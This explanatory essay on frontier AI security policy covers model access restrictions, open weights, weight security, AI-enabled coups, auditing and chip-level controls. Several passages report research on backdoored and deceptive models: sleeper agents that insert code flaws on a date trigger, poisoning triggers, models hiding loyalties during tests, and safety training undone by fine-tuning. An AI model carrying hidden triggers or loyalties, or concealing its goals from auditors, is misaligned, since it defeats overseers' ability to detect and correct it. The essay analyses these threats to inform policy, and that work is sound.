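The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without effective safeguards.

Safeguards are much weaker once people can download the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. AISI also found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. The 2024 experiment also worked on a closed OpenAI model, because the company let customers train it further. Gomes concludes from this that limits on open weights miss the real weakness. But a company that runs the model on its own machines can inspect what customers train, close their accounts and fix the vulnerability,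 whereas it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

In June, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable with most security work blocked, which also obstructed honest users. On November 30 it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

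The pause gives Anthropic time to improve its filters without exposing the public to a new model. But it has no fixed end, and Anthropic will judge when the filters are good enough. If approved customers continue to receive new versions, the gap between them and everyone else will grow until the pause ends. The pause also doesn't cover models from other companies.

### Do restrictions push people to unwatched models?

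Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves risk instead of reducing it. People who cannot use a monitored American service may turn to foreign providers or run a downloaded model on their own computers, where nobody watches for misuse. Countries without large data centres have few other options. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters.

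The argument about dependence is convincing, especially after the events of June. A country that relies on a foreign AI service can lose access without having done anything wrong, but it can keep using weights it has downloaded.

The evidence that restrictions push users to other models is weaker. Gomes cites a survey of 302 security managers, 69% of whom suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. That shows employees ignore company rules, but not that attackers refused by Anthropic find something as good. They probably switch to weaker models, in which case the restriction still slows them down. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to limits with no supervised alternative. Anthropic's October programme partly provides one, although one company and one government still control it. Gomes proposes building supervision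 into AI chips.

Restriction does the most harm when honest users obey it and attackers can avoid it. Anthropic's general models block most security work. A small firm without approval for such work may therefore be unable to test its own website with Claude, while a criminal can test the same website with a downloaded model that has no such block. The firm's disadvantage grows as downloadable models improve.

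### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that restriction works only if everyone who can build a dangerous model cooperates, and that falling costs increase the number who can. Enforcing it would therefore require more and more intrusive control, and would make society depend on the safeguards of a few companies. They also consider those safeguards unreliable, because a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. A persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, with better email filters, quicker patches and AI tools for defenders. These measures help whichever model the attacker uses.

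Recent attacks support them, since many of the British victims described earlier had neglected basic security. But the results of Glasswing show how slowly resilience can come. If maintainers clear a share r of the backlog each month, and the head start lasts h months, the share of flaws still open at the end is

e^(−r·h).

With r between 3% and 4% and h between seven and ten months, about two-thirds to four-fifths of the flaws would remain. The formula leaves out newly reported flaws, so the real backlog would be larger. Maintainers may repair the most dangerous flaws first, which would make the head start more valuable than these shares indicate.

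In this formula, doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the head start. Faster repair also excludes no one and keeps helping after other models catch up. That is a strong reason to spend more on maintainers and a fairly good reason to keep restrictions short. It doesn't justify releasing everything at once, because a head start of zero leaves every flaw open.

How long the head start lasts is uncertain. Clinton estimated that open-weight models were seven to ten months behind in advanced cyber capabilities, while a source in the Reuters report on the NSA cited 90 days for Chinese models. Both figures estimate an average gap between models that keep improving, so they can't show when an open-weight model will match a particular restricted one. A direct test would be to run each new open-weight model on the easier AISI network that Mythos Preview was the first to beat. If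 one did as well, restricting Mythos Preview would add little security, though a head start might still be justified for newer models.

### Removing knowledge of attacks

A developer can also publish a model after trying to remove the dangerous knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot took this course with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company left cyberattack material out of the training data. On a test of hacking, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% without the removal. Anyone has been able to download the weights since November 4. By early December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

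The removal lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model with the rest. An attacker who can try several times will often succeed despite a somewhat higher failure rate. Much of hacking is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, and a model that is good at programming learns to do that without any examples of attacks.

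Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a few examples can bring it back. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues left material related to biological weapons out of a model's training, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Descriptions of computer attacks are easy to find online, so an attacker could include them in a prompt to Kimi.

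The method restricts everyone equally, and nobody has to apply for permission. Defenders lose some ability too, because testing a system requires much the same knowledge as attacking it. The 9.5-point loss in hacking ability seems too small to replace a head start for defenders, but it could usefully supplement one. If a developer first let maintainers use the full model for a few months and then published the reduced version, defenders would have time to make repairs and outsiders would still get a capable model.

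### Security as a reason to buy American

Moonshot's release also matters to American politics. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarises it. According to the report, which names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, start-ups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

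Some of the danger is real, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, and a developer could train a model to misbehave only in particular circumstances. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model in 2024. It wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A power company has good reason to avoid that risk if it can.

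Other worries apply less to downloaded models than to online services. If DoorDash runs a Chinese model on its own servers, it doesn't have to send any data to China, and the developer can't switch the model off. In that respect DoorDash is more independent than the Glasswing partners were on June 12.

A rule against Chinese models would also steer buyers towards American suppliers, whose best models are mostly closed. Customers would then exchange the risk of hidden behaviour for higher prices and the possibility of losing access. The proposed American open models would avoid much of that, but only if they existed before the restrictions took effect. Hubinger's experiment also showed that hidden behaviour isn't specific to Chinese models. Testing every model used in sensitive infrastructure, whatever its origin, would address the danger more directly, although no test can yet rule out a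 well-hidden trigger. Until one can, who trained a model is a reasonable concern for a power grid, but much less so for a food delivery app.

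## Does tighter security at AI companies make a seizure of power harder or easier?

Restricting who can use a model achieves little if an attacker steals its weights and runs it without the company's safeguards. The thief would also avoid the cost of training, which can exceed $100 million for a leading model. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, RAND researcher Sella Nevo thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. The models that AISI tested in 2026 clearly matter that much.

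The measures that keep out spies also reduce the number of people who know what a company does with its best model. If some of those people tried to use the model to take power, tight security could help them hide the attempt.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which proposes five levels of security, each of which should usually stop a particular kind of attacker. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

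| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
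| 5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

AI lets attackers do more with these budgets. An amateur's $1,000 would now pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost, against AISI's hardest test network. That network had no defenders, so an amateur with a model isn't yet equal to a criminal gang. But a company that prepared for amateur attackers in 2024 is less safe now than it was then.

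The lower levels rely mostly on ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights and watching every system that holds one. At level 5 a company would also have to isolate the weights from the internet, check where its hardware came from, and stop even its administrators from copying the file. Nevo and colleagues thought no AI company could reach this level in 2024, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to get there. The agencies know how foreign spies work and have attackers skilled enough to test the defences. They can also investigate staff more deeply than an employer may. American law, for example, bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests. But an agency that provides this help learns a great deal about the company, and gains influence over it because the agency could later withdraw the help.

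### Who can afford the top level?

The protections Anthropic announced for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 were designed to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not a state that singled the company out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write down requirements for level 5. It calls for standards that are specific to AI data centres, that operators can update, and that don't slow researchers more than necessary. Lost productivity may be a large part of the cost, since researchers on an isolated network can't freely download software or share results.

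Small developers would find level 5 hardest to afford, because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If level 5 cost $500 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and one with $1 billion would spend half. The smaller company could instead rent space in a secured data centre, but the centre's owner could then shut the company down. It could also publish its weights, which would leave nothing to steal. A law that required level 5 for the strongest models would prohibit publishing their weights, and would probably leave only a few companies able to build such models.

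### How a small group could use AI to take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research group Forethought, start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could make many of those people unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier:

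- **Loyalty to the leader.** An institution replaces staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, including when the orders are illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Somebody trains a model to serve one person's interests secretly. The army or the civil service then adopts the model without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials can use a model far stronger than anything available to the people who might oppose them.

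*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to seizing power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts and other checks from within. The last route seems the easiest to begin, because the leader already has lawful authority and needs no weapons. With obedient AI systems in place of officials, the leader would also avoid the delay and possible scandal that follow when an official resigns rather than carry out an unlawful order.

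Nobody has publicly shown a model with a hidden loyalty that could support a coup, though Hubinger's experiment with unsafe code showed that simpler hidden behaviour is easy to produce. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes, but the trigger only made the models write gibberish. To support a coup, a model would have to recognise opportunities to help its beneficiary and hide its loyalty during tests, which is much harder to arrange.

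### Spies and whistleblowers

Security can stop people from copying a model and from altering it. Protection against alteration matters more for preventing hidden loyalties. If every change to the training data needs a second person's approval and leaves a permanent record, a single engineer or foreign agent will struggle to plant a hidden loyalty. Protecting the weights from being copied also delays the spread of hacking abilities. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay, argues that as these abilities spread, a smaller group can disrupt a country at a critical moment.

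Both protections usually have an exception for the company's leadership. The head of security normally reports to the chief executive, who can approve an unusual training run or tell staff not to discuss it, and secrecy rules then apply to the employees who might have objected.

Suppose each person with access to a secret project independently has a 0.1% chance of being a spy and a 2% chance of reporting an abuse of the model. In a group of n people, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.999^n, and the chance that nobody reports the abuse is 0.98^n.

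| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance that an abuse stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 600 million |
| 100 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 1% | 82% |

Real employees influence one another, so a group of 1,000 could stay silent far more often than this suggests. But cutting the group from 1,000 people to 10 removes most of the potential whistleblowers along with the potential spies. A company can avoid much of this trade-off by granting access to the weights separately from access to information about how the model is used. If 10 people can handle the weights and 1,000 can see what the model is used for, the chance that a spy can copy the weights is 1%, while 1,000 people could still witness an abuse.

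### One Western project

Some people would go further and merge the leading Western companies' work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines what such a merger would do.

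Security is the best reason to merge AI companies' projects into one. If five companies hold similar models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one loses them is 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would cut the chance of theft by about three-quarters. The state could also assign its best security staff to one place. The project would have no Western rival, so it could hold back a dangerous model without losing customers. Anyone who considers theft by a dictatorship the greatest danger, and doubts that private companies can reach security level 5, has good reason to want a merger.

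The gain in security from merging AI companies into one project may be smaller than this, because every foreign agency would concentrate on one target. A merged project might also employ as many people as the separate companies did, and the government could perhaps protect several companies to the same standard. Hadshar and Davidson add that regulation could slow a race between companies, while teams within one project might still compete. Rival companies also have reason to look for faults in each other's systems. A larger American lead might let the United States slow down, or it might persuade China to speed up.

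The main argument against a merger is that it would remove alternatives. When several companies have strong models, an army that distrusts one model can buy another, and experts can use one company's model to check a rival's for hidden loyalties. A single project would put the strongest model close to the people who command the police and the army, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. A flaw in the project's charter would then be very hard to correct.

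Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it concentrates power. Their guess seems right, because governments can improve security at several companies without merging them, but it is hard to see what could replace an independent rival. As a compromise, a single guarded project could train the basic model, and competing companies could adapt and sell it. This would limit the project's commercial power, but a loyalty hidden in the basic model could reach every customer.

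### Auditors that the company hires

If the companies stay separate, someone has to check what they do behind their security measures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

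Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves.

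The risks named in the accord include hacking and biological and chemical threats. A check of a model's alignment could reveal a hidden loyalty, but Mascellino's account mentions no check on how executives use their own models. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor. Financial audits have had the same problem for decades. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron and approved accounts that concealed its debts.

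An honest auditor would still need deep access. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have better access, since they would work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators invited by the company could still discover an abuse and, if their contract allows it, tell the public. But they couldn't stop it, and the company could end the arrangement.

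### Power to block training

In November Amodei proposed to back the evaluators with government authority (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares this to a licence to train.

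The rules on internal use address exclusive access most directly, because they would stop a company from quietly keeping a much stronger model for its own leaders. Amodei also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Until that research is fully automated, a company's leaders still need human researchers, some of whom might object to misuse.

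David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The term means that an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, received 79 applications to start a long-distance airline between 1950 and 1974 and approved none. Some supporters of regulation share the concern. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules for AI but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

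The objection is a good reason to design such a law carefully. An agency that decides which companies may enter the market can easily protect the existing ones. It is less able to do so if it tests models against published thresholds that apply to everyone, and if small developers fall below those thresholds. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power, but skilled staff from the largest companies would probably help set the capability thresholds.

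Sacks would rely on product liability instead, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Courts would make companies pay for the harm their products cause, and nobody would need permission to train a model. This avoids a new gatekeeper and may work well for ordinary harms, but it would do little against a coup, since people who had seized the government would have no reason to fear a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should face both regulation and liability.

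The government could also misuse the power to block. A president could hold up one company's training run until it agreed to drop limits on surveillance, while letting a friendlier rival go ahead. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong similarly worries that leaders could use the fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still trusts the government more than the companies. Political misuse would be harder to hide if the government had to publish its reasons and companies could quickly appeal to a court.

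### Seven founders and a trust

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, filed on October 26, 2026, shows who would receive an auditor's warning and who could act on it. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains that Amodei and six other founders belong to a company that will own a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. The public can buy shares with one vote each, but all other shareholders together can't outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days.

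The founders' control of Anthropic is limited because a separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If an auditor found that executives were using an unreleased model and deleting the records, the board could dismiss those executives, and most of its members would owe their seats to the trust rather than to the founders. The arrangement also makes it harder for investors to demand that Anthropic spend less on safety. But customers, the public and most staff have no vote on who sits on the trust, and the trust's powers can change.

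Formal votes don't always settle who is in charge. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees had this power because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. Such power isn't always a safeguard, since here it overrode the people whose job was to supervise the chief executive. If AI systems did most of the work, a similar threat would carry much less weight, and the written rules about the board and the trust would matter more.

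### Secret weights without secret conduct

Because weights fill a large file, a company can guard them without hiding much else. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and a data centre sends its customers 100,000 tokens a second, or about 400 kilobytes of text. If the company limits outgoing data to that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 29 days to copy the weights, and customers would notice at once that their answers had stopped. At the same rate, an evaluator could send out a 200-kilobyte report in half a second. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data among the protections it announced in May 2025.

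A company can therefore publish what its strongest internal model can do, which teams use it and how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work. None of this information would help anyone copy the weights. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. A legislature could then use a model as capable as the president's without holding a copy of its weights.

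Know-how is much harder to guard in this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five levels to the methods that make models better, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A useful method may be in a document, a chat message or a researcher's memory, and a short conversation can be enough to pass it on. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the alleged copying.

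A company has to restrict what employees say and whom they meet to protect its methods, but the same restrictions discourage whistleblowers. It can reduce this problem by letting staff report misconduct to an outside evaluator or a legislative committee without asking permission, even if the report reveals a trade secret. California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers at AI companies.

Military and intelligence work is the hardest to open to outsiders, because even the fact that an agency uses a model may be classified. Legislators with security clearances can still inspect this work, as they do other secret programmes, though they depend heavily on what the agency shows them. In a merged national project, nearly all the work might be classified, and those legislators might be the only outsiders who could discover abuse.

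## What could rules built into AI chips enforce?

An evaluator inside an AI company can see only what the company allows, and rival governments are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want AI chips to provide evidence of how their owners use them, or to block work that breaks a rule. These features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some need only new software on existing chips, while others need a new chip design.

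### Why regulators look at computing power

Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, sometimes more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. Unlike data or an algorithm, which anyone can copy, a chip can be in only one place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs draw enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, that sellers can refuse to supply chips, and that officials can count the operations chips perform.

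Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters, according to figures Gomes cited in 2026.

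Rules built into high-end data-centre AI chips could leave almost everyone else's devices unaffected. These chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced as of 2023, whereas trusted computing put a security chip in nearly every PC.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many still get there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

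Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), in need of research, or speculative. The table lists four of them with their ratings, and a method that engineers proposed three months later.

| Mechanism | What it reports or prevents | Readiness | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check from signal delay | Reports roughly where a chip is | Near-term, using software alone | The chip's identity and rough location |
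| Signed report of computing used | Reports how many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | When and how heavily the owner uses the chip |
| Expiring licence | Stops or slows a chip when its allowance runs out | Needs research | How quickly the owner uses up each allowance |
| Limit on linking chips | Prevents owners from building large clusters | Speculative on the chip, near-term in data-centre equipment | Which chips the owner has connected |
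| Slowing by degrees | Reduces the speed at which a chip runs AI models | Tested in simulation | Nothing by itself |

### Checking where a chip is

Satellite positioning works poorly for this purpose, because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative uses a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. As in remote attestation, the server sends a random number for the chip to sign, but it also measures the time t until the answer arrives. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

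d ≤ 300 km × t/2,

with t in milliseconds. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,500 km. Suppose the buyer said the chip would be near Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond answer shows that the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland.

Network congestion, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all make the chip seem farther away than it is, by 150 km for each extra millisecond. An owner can delay the chip's answer but can't send it faster than light. A server could produce a tighter estimate by assuming typical internet speeds, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that a smuggler could then rent a faster private line to make a distant chip look close. The check fails completely if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and loads it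 onto another chip at the approved site.

Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark server there would have to receive a chip's reply in under a millisecond to rule out that the chip is on the Chinese side. Several servers in different directions can narrow the area where the chip could be, but only if the delays are short enough.

The method reveals neither a chip's exact location nor the data it processes, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It also prevents nothing by itself. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or deliberately disconnected from the internet. The strictest security level proposed by Nevo and colleagues calls for isolating model weights from the internet, so some of the best-protected chips might be unable to respond.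 Inspectors would have to visit them instead.

Estimates of the cost of location checks have become less optimistic. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up and running a system for several years would cost less than $1 million. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the debate has neglected their serious shortcomings. It recommends combining them with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers, so that chip companies do not police their own sales.

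### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to becoming American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill's main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials can reliably tell whether someone has diverted them.

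The Act leaves the mechanism fairly open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signal-delay checks as options. These differ greatly in strength. A company that sells chips to a smuggler can easily sign a false statement, and Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand.

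In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, though its software already does some of the tracking.

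The Act was not yet law on December 4. In July, Congress had moved to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described this as a new escalation in the rivalry with China. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

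As drafted, the Chip Security Act would be a reporting law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside an approved area). Opponents still fear that the Act would lead to one.

Nvidia is acting without waiting for a law. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for data-centre operators. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the software for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It uses remote attestation to check that they are genuine and unaltered, and it estimates their location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU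 Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence reveals much more than a location check would. A program on each server continuously sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's description of the early version lists power use, errors, memory traffic and how busy the chips are. The data helps operators find faults, but it could also show Nvidia which customers are growing and which have idle capacity. A law that required only a chip's identity and rough location would need far less data.

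A smuggler would not install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, so it is most useful for tracking honest buyers' chips and narrowing the search for the rest. Honest buyers may feel they have little choice but to install it. In November the Commerce Department began to require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a computer supplier with a base in Malaysia who would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval, but who also worries about "vilifying an entire region".

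### Meters and expiring licences

A location check can't show what a chip is doing. A meter on the chip could count its operations and sign the total with a key the owner can't read, so a regulator could compare the total with a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

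An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers often get about 40% of that during training. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and each chip would report about 10^21. No single report would look unusual, so the regulator would have to know which chips had worked together and add up their reports.

The H100 already has counters for its operations and data transfers, but its designers intended them for finding faults. Ansari considers them weak evidence if the owner is determined to cheat, because software can access them through the chip's firmware. They could still be useful inside one country, where a company that falsified its reports would risk prosecution.

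Operation counts also don't show whether a chip was training an AI model or simulating the weather. Researchers have trained classifiers to tell the difference from power use, network traffic and similar signs, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against owners who disguise their work, and even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs were AI training, and a classifier were equally accurate on training and other jobs, it would catch 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others.

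More detailed proof would require the chips to record fingerprints of the model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it led from one recorded state to the next. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer hid work on 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

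1 − 0.99^300 = 95%.

This only works if the inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from. They would also need somewhere to repeat the training without exposing the developer's secrets. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has suggested using a cluster that both sides trust.

An expiring licence would let the meter limit how much a chip computes. The issuer signs a message that allows one chip to perform a set number of operations, such as 10^21. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its permanent memory, and its meter counts down from that number. The licence includes the chip's serial number, so the owner can't use it on another chip, and a running number, so the chip can reject a licence it has already used. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal speed.

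The owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet, and the issuer doesn't need to know what the chip is working on. But the issuer learns how quickly the owner uses up each allowance, and smaller allowances give it a more detailed record of use. Smaller allowances also make theft less rewarding. At the training speed above, a stolen H100 with a fresh licence for 10^21 operations could run for 29 days, but one licensed for 10^20 would stop after three.

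Licences of this kind have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own. A licence for AI chips would have to withstand owners with much stronger reasons to break it. The engineer James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each able to stop an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for defences against known attacks, such as disturbing the voltage as a chip checks a signature.

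### Limits on clusters and speed

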